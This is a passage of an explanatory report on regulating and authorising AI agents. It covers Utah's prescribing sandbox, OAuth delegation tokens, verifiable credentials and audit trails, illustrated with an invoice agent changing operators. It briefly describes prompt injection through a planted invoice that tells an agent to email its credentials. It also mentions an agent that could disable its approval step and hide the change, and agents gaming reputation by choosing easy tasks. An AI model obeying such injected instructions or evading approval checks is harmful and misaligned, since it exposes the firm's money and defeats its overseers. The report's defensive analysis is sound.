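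Utah seems to have learned from the dispute. Nolla Health, whose AI began prescribing acne treatments in October 2026, met with the licensing board before getting permission, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. Two other companies that won permission that month, August AI and Expect Fitness, need written approval before they reduce human oversight.

### Is it a medical device?

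US states regulate the practice of medicine, while the FDA regulates medical devices, which can include software. Doctronic's executives see their AI as part of the practice of medicine, and they wouldn't tell the Associated Press whether they had asked the FDA for permission. Some experts think the system falls under the FDA's authority because it makes decisions that directly affect care.

The FDA declined to comment on the pilot, saying the matter was outside its purview, according to Becker's. A version of the Associated Press story on KUER's site, *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), reports that the agency has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI office, said the state would handle its own side and "the FDA is going to figure out what it's going to figure out".

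This leaves a gap, because each regulator can assume the other is responsible. The FDA would normally want evidence about the product before it reached patients, while a medical board mostly deals with the conduct of people who already have a licence. Utah's phased review covers some of both, but at a small scale. Doctronic's agreement also requires it to obtain any federal permits it needs, so the waiver wouldn't protect it if the FDA changed its mind.

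### Could the permission move?

Doctronic's waiver would not cover a Utah clinic group that wanted to run the company's software itself. It covers only the service in Doctronic's proposal, and only doctors whom Doctronic employs or contracts. Doctronic could transfer the waiver with the office's written consent, but the agreement sets no criteria for approving a new operator and no deadline for a decision. So far the state has preferred to make a new agreement with each company. August AI's system does much the same job as Doctronic's, but it got its own agreement with its own safeguards, as Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes.

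The waiver can't move to another state, because Utah's division can only promise not to enforce Utah's rules. Clinical AI has no equivalent of the nurses' compact. Doctronic's founders have talked with officials in Texas, Arizona and Missouri, and are considering a national route instead of going state by state.

| Terms that follow the software | Terms that bind the company | Terms that apply only in Utah |
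|---|---|---|
| The list of medicines and the ban on new prescriptions | Monthly reports and reports of harm | The promise not to enforce state licensing rules |
| The questions it must ask and the cases it must pass to a doctor | Responsibility for monitoring the system | Patients who live in Utah |
| Review by doctors in three phases | Protection of the state against claims | Pharmacists and reviewing doctors with Utah licences |
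| A log of every decision | The ban on transfer without consent | The 12-month term and the office's power to end it |

Another state could copy the terms in the first column and might accept Utah's results as evidence. It would need to know which version of the system produced those results, but the agreement doesn't tie the permission to a version. Doctronic's safety plan includes regularly updating the clinical guidelines and using patient outcomes in training, so the system that doctors reviewed in March may not be the one running in October.

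If Firm A ran its invoice agent under a waiver like this, Firm B would need the state's consent or its own waiver, and would have to take on the reporting and the liability. It is harder to decide whether Firm B's agent should go back to Phase One. Firm A's results are some evidence of how the software performs, but little evidence of whether Firm B's staff would notice a bad payment and stop the next one. The state could reasonably ask Firm B for a shorter period of full review if it runs the same version.

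## Delegation tokens that let an agent act for someone

A regulator's permit doesn't give the invoice agent access to anyone's money. Firm A has to grant that access itself. The quickest way is to hand over the finance manager's banking password, but it is safer to give the agent a token, a short digital pass that it presents with each request. A token can be limited to certain payments and set to expire after an hour.

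The usual system for issuing such tokens is OAuth, which is nearly two decades old and is often used when a screen asks whether an app may read someone's calendar. A group within the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, maintains OAuth. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, describes how the group has begun to re-examine long-standing assumptions, partly because software agents now act with less human involvement.

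### Why the agent shouldn't have the password

With the manager's password, the agent could do anything the manager can, such as approve a 50,000-euro payment or add a supplier. Because the agent would be impersonating the manager, Firm A couldn't tell their actions apart, and could cut the agent off only by changing the password.

The agent might also give the password away. A fraudster could hide instructions in an invoice for the agent to email its login details, an attack known as prompt injection. In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) therefore propose keeping all credentials away from the language model. The ordinary software around the model would hold them and attach them to requests, so the model couldn't reveal them.

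*Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns against sharing a person's credentials with agents and against using static API keys, which work like passwords for software. Anyone who finds a key can use it, and it typically gives access to a whole service.

### How OAuth issues, checks and renews a token

OAuth puts an authorisation server between the agent and the account. This server decides whether to issue a token, and in this example Firm A's bank runs it.

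1. The agent's software sends the manager to the bank's login page with a request for a particular permission.
2. The manager logs in there, so the agent never sees the password, and approves the request.
3. The authorisation server sends the agent's software a one-time code.
4. The software proves its own identity to the server and exchanges the code for an access token.
5. The software presents the token to the bank's payment system with each payment.

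Kasselman and colleagues recommend this procedure when a person delegates to an agent. Their document is an Internet-Draft, a working proposal that expires after six months unless someone updates it. Version 03 dates from July 2026 and expires on 7 January 2027. As Flanagan warns, a draft doesn't become a standard just because the OAuth group discusses it.

An access token for the invoice agent might contain the following:

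| Entry | Technical name | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | iss | The bank's authorisation server |
| Principal | sub | Firm A |
| Agent | client_id | The invoice agent that Firm A runs |
| Intended recipient | aud | The bank's payment system |
| Scope | scope | Approve invoices of up to 5,000 euros each and 20,000 euros a day, from the supplier account, to suppliers on file |
| Time of issue | iat | Day 40, 09:00 |
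| Expiry | exp | Day 40, 10:00 |
| Token number | jti | 7316 |

The server adds a digital signature, which would no longer match if someone changed 5,000 to 50,000. When a request arrives, the payment system checks the signature, the intended recipient and the expiry time, then compares the payment with the scope. It refuses a payment of 5,200 euros, or one of 400 euros that arrives at 10:01. If the agent has already spent 17,500 euros that day, it also refuses a payment of 4,000. The payment system has to keep that running total itself because the token can't supply it.

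Traditional OAuth scopes are coarse, often just a label such as "payments". NIST points to the Rich Authorization Requests extension, which can express finer limits.

Some tokens are random strings that carry no information, so the payment system has to check with the authorisation server whether the token is still active and what it covers. This takes longer, but the server can report immediately that Firm A has cancelled the permission. A payment system that relies only on the token's contents may accept it until 10:00, even if Firm A has cancelled the permission.

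Anyone who has an ordinary access token can use it. NIST recommends tying tokens to a secret key, so that the agent must prove it holds the key and a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

After an hour, the agent needs a new access token, and the manager may not be available to approve it. OAuth handles this with a refresh token, a longer-lived token that the agent's software sends only to the authorisation server. If the permission is still valid, the server issues another access token. Firm A's 90-day limit would apply to these renewals, so after day 90 the manager would have to log in and approve the agent again.

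The one-hour expiry therefore does little against someone who steals the refresh token. It also doesn't help if Firm A forgets about the agent, because the agent's software can keep renewing its access. Firm A needs the 90-day limit to be a fixed end date that renewals can't extend.

### Three tokens for the person, the agent and the permission

An ordinary access token identifies the software making a request to the bank, but contains little information about how that software works or what it can't do. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose adding that information with three linked tokens. Their proposal builds on OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth that handles logins. The company that runs the login service, such as Google, is called the OpenID provider.

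The user's ID token is the one that OpenID Connect already issues when somebody logs in. It would identify Firm A's finance manager.

The agent-ID token identifies the agent and can also describe its abilities and limitations. South and colleagues give the example of a text-only agent that helps a doctor with diagnosis. It logs in to a patient portal with the doctor's basic credentials. Because it can't process a specialist's video assessment, it bases its diagnosis on the written notes alone. With information about this limitation, the portal could have asked a person to review the video.

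The delegation token contains the permission, with its scope and expiry. The manager signs it, and it includes references to the other two tokens, such as a hash of each. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. A service that receives the delegation token can therefore check that this manager authorised this agent, and can detect a mismatch if someone attaches the permission to another agent's ID.

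The manager would log in, register the agent with the OpenID provider and then sign the delegation token. The token could also include an address where the bank can check for revocation and another where the bank can report what the agent did.

South and colleagues discuss an attack called instance spoofing, in which someone uses a legitimate agent's ID for their own copy of the agent. Firm B could do this by accident if its copy still contained Firm A's secret keys.

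The design may also require the manager to sign in separately for every service the agent uses, and it lets the OpenID provider see which services those are. South and colleagues consider credentials that a service can check without a shared login system, which would reduce both problems but need more work to run at scale.

### Turning plain language into enforceable limits

A finance manager is more likely to write "pay our usual suppliers, but nothing from the payroll account" than computer code. South and colleagues propose having a language model translate this instruction into a formal rule, which the manager reviews, corrects if necessary and approves. Ordinary software then enforces the rule, so a fraudster who later fools the agent still can't get money out of the payroll account.

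This works best for limits on resources, such as accounts, files and sums of money, because software can list and check them. Limits on tasks are harder to enforce. For example, a payment system can't enforce "Don't pay anything suspicious" unless somebody decides what counts as suspicious. South and colleagues would still let the user give the agent such instructions, with the resource limits as a backstop.

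The translation can go wrong in ways that a busy manager would miss. *Agent Operation Authorization*, a draft by Liu, Zhu and Krishnan (2026), contains an unintended example. A user asks an agent to add "something cheap" to a shopping cart on the night of 11 November. The approval screen offers items "under $50", but the sample rule allows any transaction of 50 dollars or less. The rule would accept an item that costs exactly 50 dollars, which the user didn't approve, and reject two 30-dollar items bought together, which the user probably did approve. The draft is also inconsistent about "night". The screen gives a deadline of 23:59, while a later table suggests that "night" could mean midnight to 6 a.m.

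These slips are in an illustration, but a similar one in Firm A's limits could be expensive. Liu and colleagues' design at least makes such slips traceable. The authorisation server creates and signs a record of the exact text on the screen, the user's click and the time. If Firm A later disputes a payment, an investigator can compare what the manager approved with the rule the bank enforced.

Another safeguard is to ask the manager again before a risky payment. Kasselman and colleagues would let the authorisation server send a request to the manager's phone, and they insist that clicking "yes" in the agent's window isn't enough. But NIST warns that people who receive too many requests start approving them without reading them. Firm A could reserve the requests for new suppliers and unusually large invoices, but it would have to rely on the payment limit for all other payments.

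### Authority should shrink at each step

Each agent in a chain of delegation should receive less authority than the one before. Here the chain starts with the finance manager, who can approve payments of up to 50,000 euros.

| Who delegates | Who receives | Limit per payment | Total | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance manager | Invoice agent | 5,000 euros | 20,000 euros a day | 90 days |
| Invoice agent | Agent for utility bills | 1,000 euros | 3,000 euros a day | 7 days |
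| Agent for utility bills | Payment program | 240 euros | One electricity bill | 10 minutes |

If a fraudster takes over the payment program, Firm A can lose at most 240 euros through it. The program can't pay a 400-euro bill, even though the agent that hired it could.

Under Liu and colleagues' draft, the invoice agent can't simply write a token for the utility agent. It has to ask the authorisation server, which checks four things:

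- The invoice agent's own token is valid and came from this server.
- Firm A allowed the agent to delegate.
- The requested permission is strictly narrower than the original.
- The utility agent is the agent it claims to be.

The server then issues a new token with a signed record of the delegation. Version 02 of this draft expired after six months, on 17 September 2026, so it is at most a guide to how a standard might develop.

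Narrower permissions can still add up to more than the original limit. If the invoice agent, which can spend 20,000 euros a day, gave five helpers 5,000 euros a day each, together they could spend 25,000. The bank therefore has to count all their payments against Firm A's original daily limit.

The "strictly narrower" rule can also cause problems when an agent has to be replaced. If the invoice agent breaks down, the spare copy that takes over needs the same authority, which the rule stops the agent from passing on. Firm A should approve the spare directly, because an agent that could pass on its full authority could also pass it to a copy that nobody at Firm A knows about.

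Kasselman and colleagues recommend a narrower kind of token for the last step. Suppose the bank's payment system consists of several smaller programs that pass the agent's access token along. An attacker who finds the token in a log file could use it to start another, larger payment. The bank can avoid this by exchanging the access token for a transaction token, which is valid only for one payment with fixed details. If someone changes the amount from 240 euros to 2,400, the token is not valid for that payment.

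All of this is easier when one authorisation server oversees the whole chain. If the utility agent belongs to another company, its bank may have no agreement with Firm A and no way to tell whether each step narrowed the permission. The IETF's *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), an August draft, notes that often only the issuer's policy enforces this narrowing, and an outside service can't verify it from the token. Kasselman and colleagues propose that the agent obtain a signed statement from its own server and exchange it for a token at the other company's server. The second server must still trust the first.

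### Recording who acted for whom

When the payment program pays the electricity bill, the bank needs to record who delegated the payment as well as the transfer of 240 euros. In Liu and colleagues' design, the program's token contains a delegation chain with the newest step first. Each entry lists the agent that delegated, the number of its token and the time, and has the authorisation server's signature. The server writes the entries because an agent could otherwise invent its own delegation history.

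An auditor could then trace the payment from the program to the utility agent, the invoice agent, and finally Firm A and the manager's approval. The chain also helps Firm A stop everything at once, because if the firm revokes the invoice agent's permission, the server can use the token numbers to find the permissions that came from it.

The chain shows who had authority, and the bank's log has to show how they used it. Kasselman and colleagues require a tamper-evident log with at least these entries:

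- the agent's identifier, and the person or system it acted for
- the resource, the action requested and the decision to allow or refuse it
- the time and a number that links related requests
- any information about risk that affected the decision
- any later revocation or correction, and its cause

Firm A needs to know about refused payments as much as completed ones. If the agent has tried to pay the same unknown supplier 30 times, Firm A should find out even though the bank blocked every attempt.

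Even a complete log at the bank covers only what happened there. The utility agent's operator has its own records, perhaps in a different format and with different reference numbers for the same request. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, argues that existing logs and permission systems each capture part of an event but give organisations no common way to link the user's intention, the chain of delegation and the result. The proposal calls for a shared format for audit records and a way to send the linking information with web requests, and possibly inside OAuth tokens.

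The IETF declined Kühlewind's request for a meeting on the subject in July 2026, but the session went ahead in San Francisco that November. It was a "birds of a feather" session, which the IETF uses to discuss whether a problem needs a working group. The agenda set aside 30 of the 90 minutes for open discussion of what a working group should cover, and excluded presentations of draft solutions. A common audit format is therefore at an earlier stage than the tokens.

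A more complete record is also more intrusive. After the San Francisco meetings, Flanagan gave the example of someone who asks an agent to find a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer knowing. An airline would ordinarily learn only that someone had looked at flights. A record of the user's intention, passed from service to service, could also reveal the medical condition and the interview. For the invoice agent, Firm A could keep the full reasons in its own files and send the bank only a reference number, which an auditor could use in a dispute.

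### What NIST recommends

In February 2026, NIST asked for comments on a possible project to show how companies can apply identity standards to agents (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*). It received around 650 emailed responses, most with dozens of pages of attachments, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*.

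In its August post, NIST favours building on existing standards such as OAuth. Each agent should have its own identifier and credentials, linked to the person or system that operates it. Its tokens should be short-lived, narrow in scope and valid only at a particular service. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity work, told a conference that respondents disagreed about whether agents need new standards, but more wanted to adapt existing ones.

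That is probably right for an agent inside one company, where Firm A can decide which login system everyone uses. The problem is harder for consumers, because a shop has no control over the agent a customer brings and may not be able to tell the agent from the customer if both use the same password. NIST concludes that the secure method also has to be the easy one, or people will keep sharing passwords. It plans to publish further guidance and aims first to set baseline requirements for identifying agents, distinguishing them from people and establishing who delegated to them.

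### The user's consent and the service's consent

Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity is about whether an agent also needs the platform's permission, which the user can't give. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an agent that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon sued in November 2025, arguing that Perplexity had no permission to enter its systems this way and had disguised the agent as an ordinary browser. Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a customer should be able to do what the customer can.

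In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco found strong evidence that Perplexity's Comet entered Amazon accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. She ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued. A federal appeals court soon put that order on hold, and neither ruling decided the case.

A delegation token can prove that a customer authorised an agent to spend 50 dollars, but the shop may still refuse to deal with agents. Such a dispute is less likely under OAuth, where the service normally controls or trusts the authorisation server and has agreed to accept its tokens. It arises when the service doesn't offer OAuth and the agent uses the customer's login instead.

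Services have good reasons to want a say in which agents use them, including fraud and the load that automated requests put on their systems. They also have commercial reasons because, as Flanagan points out, an agent that compares prices and buys without seeing an advertisement threatens some business models. If every shop could exclude outside agents for that reason, customers might be left with only the agent each shop provides.

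Many websites already have a file called robots.txt, which asks automated visitors to stay out of certain pages. South and colleagues suggest that a site could also use it to direct agents to a separate entry point where they present their credentials. The file has no legal force, so this would help agents that are willing to follow the rules but wouldn't stop the others. Firm A should check that a supplier's portal accepts agents before it sends one there, even if the firm's own token permits the visit.

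### What happens to the tokens when the operator changes

Firm A's tokens should stop working when Firm B takes over the invoice agent, because they represent permission that Firm A gave. Firm B's manager has to log in to Firm B's bank, approve new limits and let that bank's server issue new tokens.

Firm A should cancel the refresh token first, because the agent could otherwise keep renewing its access until day 90. Any access token already in use may work for up to another hour unless the bank checks with the authorisation server. The utility agent and other helpers may also have tokens to cancel, some issued by servers at other companies.

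Suppliers also need to know about the handover. South and colleagues discuss "apparent authority", a legal doctrine under which an agent's acts can bind a principal if an outsider reasonably believed the agent had permission. Courts haven't settled how this applies to AI agents. A supplier that has dealt with Firm A's agent for two months might reasonably assume that it still acts for Firm A, so a notice with the handover date could prevent a dispute over an order the agent places after that date.

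The agent's identifier should change too. In Kasselman and colleagues' scheme, an identifier is unique within one organisation's systems, so the copy at Firm B would get a new one. Flanagan reports that participants in San Francisco discussed how OAuth's client identifiers blur the difference between a piece of software and a particular running copy of it. If the identifier named only the developer's product, a log might not show whether Firm A's copy or Firm B's had made a payment.

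The case is different when an accounting practice runs the agent for a client and the client moves to another practice, because the operator changes but the principal and the bank account stay the same. The client could reuse its payment limits and supplier list, which would save most of the work of setting up permission. It should still have the bank issue new tokens, because the old practice may have kept copies of the keys and the audit trail has to show which practice was running the agent.

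## Credentials that a new operator can check

A company that gets a request from another company's agent has to decide whether that agent has the authority it claims. It could call the agent's company each time, but *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) gives three reasons to avoid this. The call slows every request, requests fail while the other company's server is down, and the other company learns when and where its agent uses its authority. The Internet-Draft, which expires in March 2027, proposes that the receiving company decide using only what the agent presents and what the receiver has already stored. It lists ten requirements and deliberately doesn't choose a technology to meet them.

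Reece addresses the case where Firm A's agent makes requests in another firm's systems while Firm A still runs it. A change of operator creates a similar need. Firm B and its bank want to check the audit firm's certificate, and perhaps a reference from Firm A, but they can't count on Firm A to answer questions about an agent it no longer runs.

### How a verifiable credential works

A verifiable credential is a signed statement in a standard format, which the recipient can check without contacting whoever issued it. Kalyanasundaram, in *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents*, describes three roles: issuer, holder and verifier. For the audit firm's certificate, the process could work like this:

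1. The audit firm (the issuer) tests the agent and writes a statement with the agent's identifier, the version it tested, the result and an expiry date.
2. It signs the statement with a private key and publishes the matching public key.
3. The agent's software (the holder) stores the credential in a digital wallet.
4. Firm B's bank (the verifier) asks for the credential and sends a random number. The agent's software signs a reply that includes the number, which shows that it has the agent's key and isn't replaying an old reply.
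5. The bank looks up the audit firm's public key and checks both signatures, the expiry date and a recent list of cancelled credentials.
6. The bank checks that it accepts this audit firm as an issuer.

The audit firm has no part in the last three steps, so it doesn't learn which bank asked. Some formats also let the holder reveal only part of a credential, so the agent could show the bank its test result and leave out who paid for the test.

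The technology is fairly mature for people's documents. The World Wide Web Consortium made the current format a web standard in May 2025, and EU law requires every member state to offer its citizens a wallet for such credentials. Using the technology for agents is newer. In *Authorising Autonomous Agents at Scale*, Deville argues for this use on behalf of the Decentralized Identity Foundation, which promotes these standards, but concedes that registering identifiers and checking for cancellations take time. Someone also has to manage the keys of agents that may exist for only fifteen minutes.

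### Which issuers to trust

A valid signature shows which key signed a statement, but not who owns the key. Anyone could publish a key under the audit firm's name. According to Reece, technology can fully solve the problem of finding a key, but not the problem of establishing that it belongs to a particular real organisation. Someone has to confirm that at first contact, for example by checking a company register and phoning the firm. After that, the audit firm can sign each new key with its old one, so the bank doesn't have to repeat the check.

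The bank also needs to know whether the audit firm can test invoice agents well. Kalyanasundaram proposes a shared trust registry, a list of acceptable issuers, but he considers how companies should fill and maintain such lists an unsolved problem.

### Madhira's proposal for portable permissions

A genuine credential is of little use if the receiver misunderstands it. Firm A might write "limit: 5,000" to mean the limit for each payment, while the bank reads it as a daily total. *Digital Identity for Agentic Systems* (Madhira, 2026) proposes a common way to write and interpret permissions, so that unrelated companies reach the same decision about the same request.

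Two business cases motivate the proposal. In the first, an insurer's agents assess a claim, negotiate with other companies and pay within minutes or hours. In the second, an agent collects an aircraft part's test certificates as the part moves from supplier to supplier. Each supplier wants to prove that the part meets the specification without revealing its manufacturing process, and the evidence may have to withstand scrutiny years later. Madhira constructed both cases from professional experience, so they illustrate the need but don't measure how common it is.

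Every credential must identify the agent, identify the issuer, list the permitted actions and set conditions on them. There are four basic types of condition:

| Part of the credential | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Agent | The copy that Firm A runs |
| Issuer | Firm A |
| Permitted action | Approve a payment |
| Condition: number | At most 5,000 euros |
| Condition: time | From day 1 to day 90 |
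| Condition: list | Only suppliers on file |
| Condition: text pattern | Only invoices whose reference starts with Firm A's code |

The receiver must refuse the request if any condition fails, if it doesn't recognise a condition's type, or if the request lacks information needed to check a condition. It can add stricter rules but can't relax the issuer's.

In Madhira's worked example, an insurer lets its agent settle two kinds of car claim for between 500 and 5,000 dollars on a single day. The agent asks a body shop's system to accept 3,200 dollars for a collision. The system checks the signature, the issuer, the intended recipient and the agent's key, and confirms that the credential hasn't expired or been cancelled. It then checks the action, each condition, and the body shop's own rule that every request must include a case number. This request passes every check, but if the agent asks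 for 7,500 dollars, the system refuses and records which condition failed.

The basic version doesn't limit total spending. Madhira proposes an optional extension in which the credential names a trusted record of what the agent has already spent, and the receiver refuses the payment if it can't get a recent figure. Firm A's daily limit of 20,000 euros would need this extension.

Systems may also use different names for the same thing. If Firm A's credential limits the "amount" and the bank's system has separate fields for the amount before and after tax, someone has to decide which field the limit applies to. Madhira proposes that industry bodies publish approved translations. If a translation is wrong, the bank could still enforce the limit correctly but on the wrong number. Madhira accepts this risk so that companies can keep their own systems.

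Madhira provides a specification and pseudocode but no test results, and leaves a working implementation, speed measurements and a shared set of test cases for later. The claim that independent receivers would agree therefore rests on reasoning about the design, and the tax example suggests where it might fail.

"Portable" here means that many receivers can interpret the permission, not that it remains valid when the operator changes. Only one identified agent may present the credential, so Firm B's copy of the agent couldn't use Firm A's permission. Madhira also advises companies against passing delegated authority to each other, because a break-in at one could then expose the other, and it would be hard to tell whose controls had failed.

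### Who makes a claim, which copy it covers and when it goes stale

Competence is harder to certify than permission, because Firm A can decide what it permits, but the audit firm has to find out what the agent can do. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) discuss certificates for an agent's tools, its capabilities, how independently it may act and how it handles sensitive information. They ask who should make each claim, how anyone can tell that a certificate belongs to the instance they are dealing with, and when someone should revoke it. They leave these questions open, but Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system, described in *AgentDID*, that answers parts of them.

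In AgentDID, specialist issuers make the claims about an agent. An issuer looks for a watermark in the agent's text to identify the model, tests each tool and runs standard benchmarks. The security proof assumes that issuers do this correctly, so it doesn't cover careless or corrupt issuers. By contrast, many agents today publish their own description, called an Agent Card. Otsuka and colleagues point out that no third party vouches for the claims in these cards.

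Each agent has a key for everyday signing, and its controller has a separate key for changing the agent's registration. The everyday key ties a credential to an instance only as long as nobody copies the key, so the design is still vulnerable to the instance spoofing that South and colleagues discuss.

AgentDID adds a live check to the credential to deal with stale claims. The verifier sets a small task, such as summarising a text, fetching the date and computing a hash, and times the reply. It can also compare hashes of the conversation so far to see whether the agent has lost track of it. The check detects an agent that has crashed or lost a tool. But another model with the same tools could pass, so a pass doesn't prove that Firm B runs the version the audit firm tested.

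Xu and colleagues registered agents on a test version of the Ethereum blockchain and measured speed and cost:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Time to register an agent | 15.37 seconds |
| Estimated cost to register on the main network | 0.88 dollars |
| Average size of a credential | 1.23 kilobytes |
| Time to authenticate | About 6.5 seconds |
| Time for the whole check, with 1 to 50 pairs of agents at once | About 13.5 seconds |
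| Checks completed per second | 0.07 with one pair, 3.25 with 50 |

Registration happens once, so its cost and delay hardly matter. But a 13.5-second check before every payment would add almost four hours to a run of 1,000 consecutive invoices. The bank could instead run the full check once a day and use ordinary tokens in between. Xu and colleagues tested only fifty pairs, far short of the millions of agents they have in mind, and they measured performance without reporting any attempted attacks.

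### Moving the invoice agent to Firm B

Suppose Firm A stops using the invoice agent on day 60 of its 90-day grant, and Firm B takes it over. Published proposals cover parts of each step but not the whole handover, so the last column is inference.

| Step | What published proposals cover | Inference for a change of operator |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A ends its grants | Cancelling a permission and everything derived from it | Finish the invoices in progress first, then get the bank's confirmation |
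| Firm A removes its data | Moving memory without moving authority | Firm B starts from the developer's clean copy |
| Firm B checks the proof of competence | Comparing hashes of the model, prompt and tools | Test again only what Firm B changes |
| Firm A discloses the record of conduct | Signed records for each kind of work | A standard summary that both firms agreed on in advance |
| Firm B makes a new 90-day grant | Limited credentials that expire | A lower payment limit for the first month |
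| Both firms keep audit records | Signed records of each decision | One handover record with both firms' signatures |

Once the agent has finished the invoices in progress, Firm A cancels its grant and everything derived from it. That isn't enough if the agent can also log in as its principal. Reece warns that in this case a credential establishes only what authority the agent presented, not what it used. A forgotten password in the agent's files would allow such a login. Getting a clean copy from the developer is therefore safer for Firm B than relying on Firm A to find and delete every key and supplier price. If Firm A had trained the model on its own invoices, Firm B should take the version from before that training, because removing particular facts from a trained model is difficult. Firm A still keeps its invoices and logs in its own archive for tax and disputes.

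### Does Firm B run what the audit firm tested?

The audit firm's certificate has to identify exactly what the firm tested. *Anumati* (2026) describes a hash computed from the model's name, the agent's tools and its configuration, including the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions). The receiver chooses whether to require a new evaluation after any change or only after a new version. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) ties a certificate to the model version and a hash of the tools. Changing a tool ends the agent's access, but adding memories or preferences doesn't. If a tool's code is secret, the hash covers only its public description, so the supplier could change the code without changing the hash.

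If any change voided the certificate, it would fail at almost every handover, because Firm B has to replace Firm A's approval rules and connect the agent to its own accounting software. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) is stricter still, and lists a new owner among the changes that ordinarily void an agent's profile. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) requires both fresh evidence and fresh authorisation when agents come under a new source of authority. Starting again at each handover makes sense for Firm A's permission to spend its money, but it would also make Firm B pay to retest software that hadn't changed.

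*R-BED* (2026) offers a better model for the certificate. Each piece of evidence lists the components it depends on, and a change may require nothing, a review by a person or a new test. Firm B's changes might be sorted like this:

- **A new company name in the prompt:** no further check.
- **New approval rules:** a person reviews whether the old results still apply.
- **New accounting software:** the audit firm retests whether the agent matches invoices to orders correctly.
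- **A new model:** the audit firm repeats all its tests.

This relies on someone predicting which changes matter. They might not foresee, for example, that an instruction never to miss an early-payment discount could make the agent rush its checks on a suspicious invoice. Rerunning a short set of fraud tests after any change to the instructions would be a sensible precaution. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that an agent can gain new powers without any change to its own code, for example when a tool's supplier changes what the tool does. The bank or Firm B therefore also has to watch for changes after the handover.

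Firm B would normally compute the hash itself, so its bank has to trust what the firm says it is running. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) proposes a standard description of the software around a model. It warns that an agent able to switch off an approval step could also leave that change out of the description.

One way to check is to test the service from outside, as *CertClaim* (2026) does to determine whether a coding-agent service runs the model it claims to. Across 18 settings its average score was 0.992, on a scale where 1 is perfect separation of honest from dishonest services and 0.5 is chance. No earlier method averaged above 0.77, and three of them wrongly flagged between 14.6% and 20% of honest services even when nothing had changed. None of the methods, including CertClaim, could reliably detect a model lightly blended with its predecessor. Nobody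 has shown that the method works for invoice agents, but a bank could use something similar for spot checks.

### A reference that Firm A may not want to give

Firm B would like to know how the agent performed at Firm A, where it approved real payments for two months. Since the full log is confidential, Firm A could provide a summary with the number of payments of each type and size, the errors, the refused requests and the agent's version, without naming suppliers. If Firm A has only one supplier in some category, it should merge that category with another in the summary, or Firm B could work out what that supplier charges.

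A single score would hide differences in how an agent performs across kinds of work. *AgentReputation* (2026) proposes a separate record for each kind, showing the agent's success rate, how thoroughly the results were verified and how recent they are. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) similarly envisages signed credentials for specific skills, and warns that an agent can build a good history by choosing low-risk tasks.

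Firm A may have good reasons to say nothing. Firm B could be a competitor, the errors could embarrass Firm A's own staff, and Firm A might fear being sued if Firm B relied on a favourable summary and lost money. Firm A could also be too generous, for instance if the developer offered it a discount in return for praise.

Public records can make it harder to hide bad results. *Foresight Arena* (2026) records AI agents' forecasts on a blockchain, so a buyer can recalculate the scores and a developer can't leave out the failures. That works because everyone can eventually see whether a forecast was right, but whether Firm A should have paid an invoice depends on private documents. Firm A could deposit a hash of each month's summary with the audit firm, which would stop it from rewriting a bad month later, but the numbers could have been false from the start. Firm A's bank could confirm some of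 the numbers, such as how many payments were reversed.

Open reviews are a poor substitute for credentials. Since January 2026, anyone has been able to register or review an agent through ERC-8004, a set of public registries on Ethereum. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found that most reviews contained no evidence that the reviewer had ever dealt with the agent. On Base, one of the networks it studied, only 6.2% of reviewers had a payment history in the system it examined. *AgentValve* (2026) reports that a single top score would lift the typical rated agent above a trust threshold of 90 out of 100, and that submitting one costs about 5.5 cents on Ethereum. Operators may also be able to escape bad reviews, since *Tempting the Agent* (2026) notes that they can often create a new identity cheaply.

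A permanent name for the agent would make its record easier to follow. *SoulAuth* (2026) describes a naming scheme in which an agent keeps its name when it moves to another organisation. But if Firm A kept a copy running, both copies would have a claim to the name. The record should therefore identify the version and the operator, so that Firm B's mistakes don't count against Firm A's copy.

The simplest remedy for withheld references is to require them in advance. The developer's contract could require every operator to release a standard summary when it stops using the agent, and could limit the operator's liability for honest mistakes in the summary. If Firm A still refused, Firm B should treat the record as missing rather than bad. Otherwise Firm A could keep a competitor from using the agent by staying silent.

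### Firm B's grant and the two sets of records

Firm B makes a new 90-day grant, and the 30 days left on Firm A's grant don't carry over. A lower payment limit for the first month fits the suggestion in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that less trusted agents should have lower transaction limits and more oversight. Firm B could lift that limit sooner if the agent has a good reference.

When a payment needs a person's approval, Reece requires the approval to cover only that exact payment, work only once and remain valid after a refused attempt. If the manager approved 4,000 euros for a new supplier, a fraudster couldn't reuse the approval for a second payment or invalidate it with a slightly wrong request. Two teams have reported partial implementations, but neither can yet keep the approval requirement attached to a permission when one agent delegates that permission to another. Reece says his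 own implementation exercises all ten requirements, but he doesn't describe how.

Firm A keeps its records up to the handover, and Firm B starts its own with its first test. Madhira proposes that the receiver sign a record of every decision, including refusals, that lists the result of each condition. The record should also note how well the operator protected the agent's keys, which could help an insurer or a court distinguish a bad payment rule from a stolen key. Such records can reveal a lot about a business, so Madhira recommends storing a hash of the credential instead of the credential itself and setting a date for deleting details that won't be needed in a dispute.

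The handover record that both firms sign should state the time, the agent's version, the cancelled permissions and the start of Firm B's grant.

### When audit firms compete

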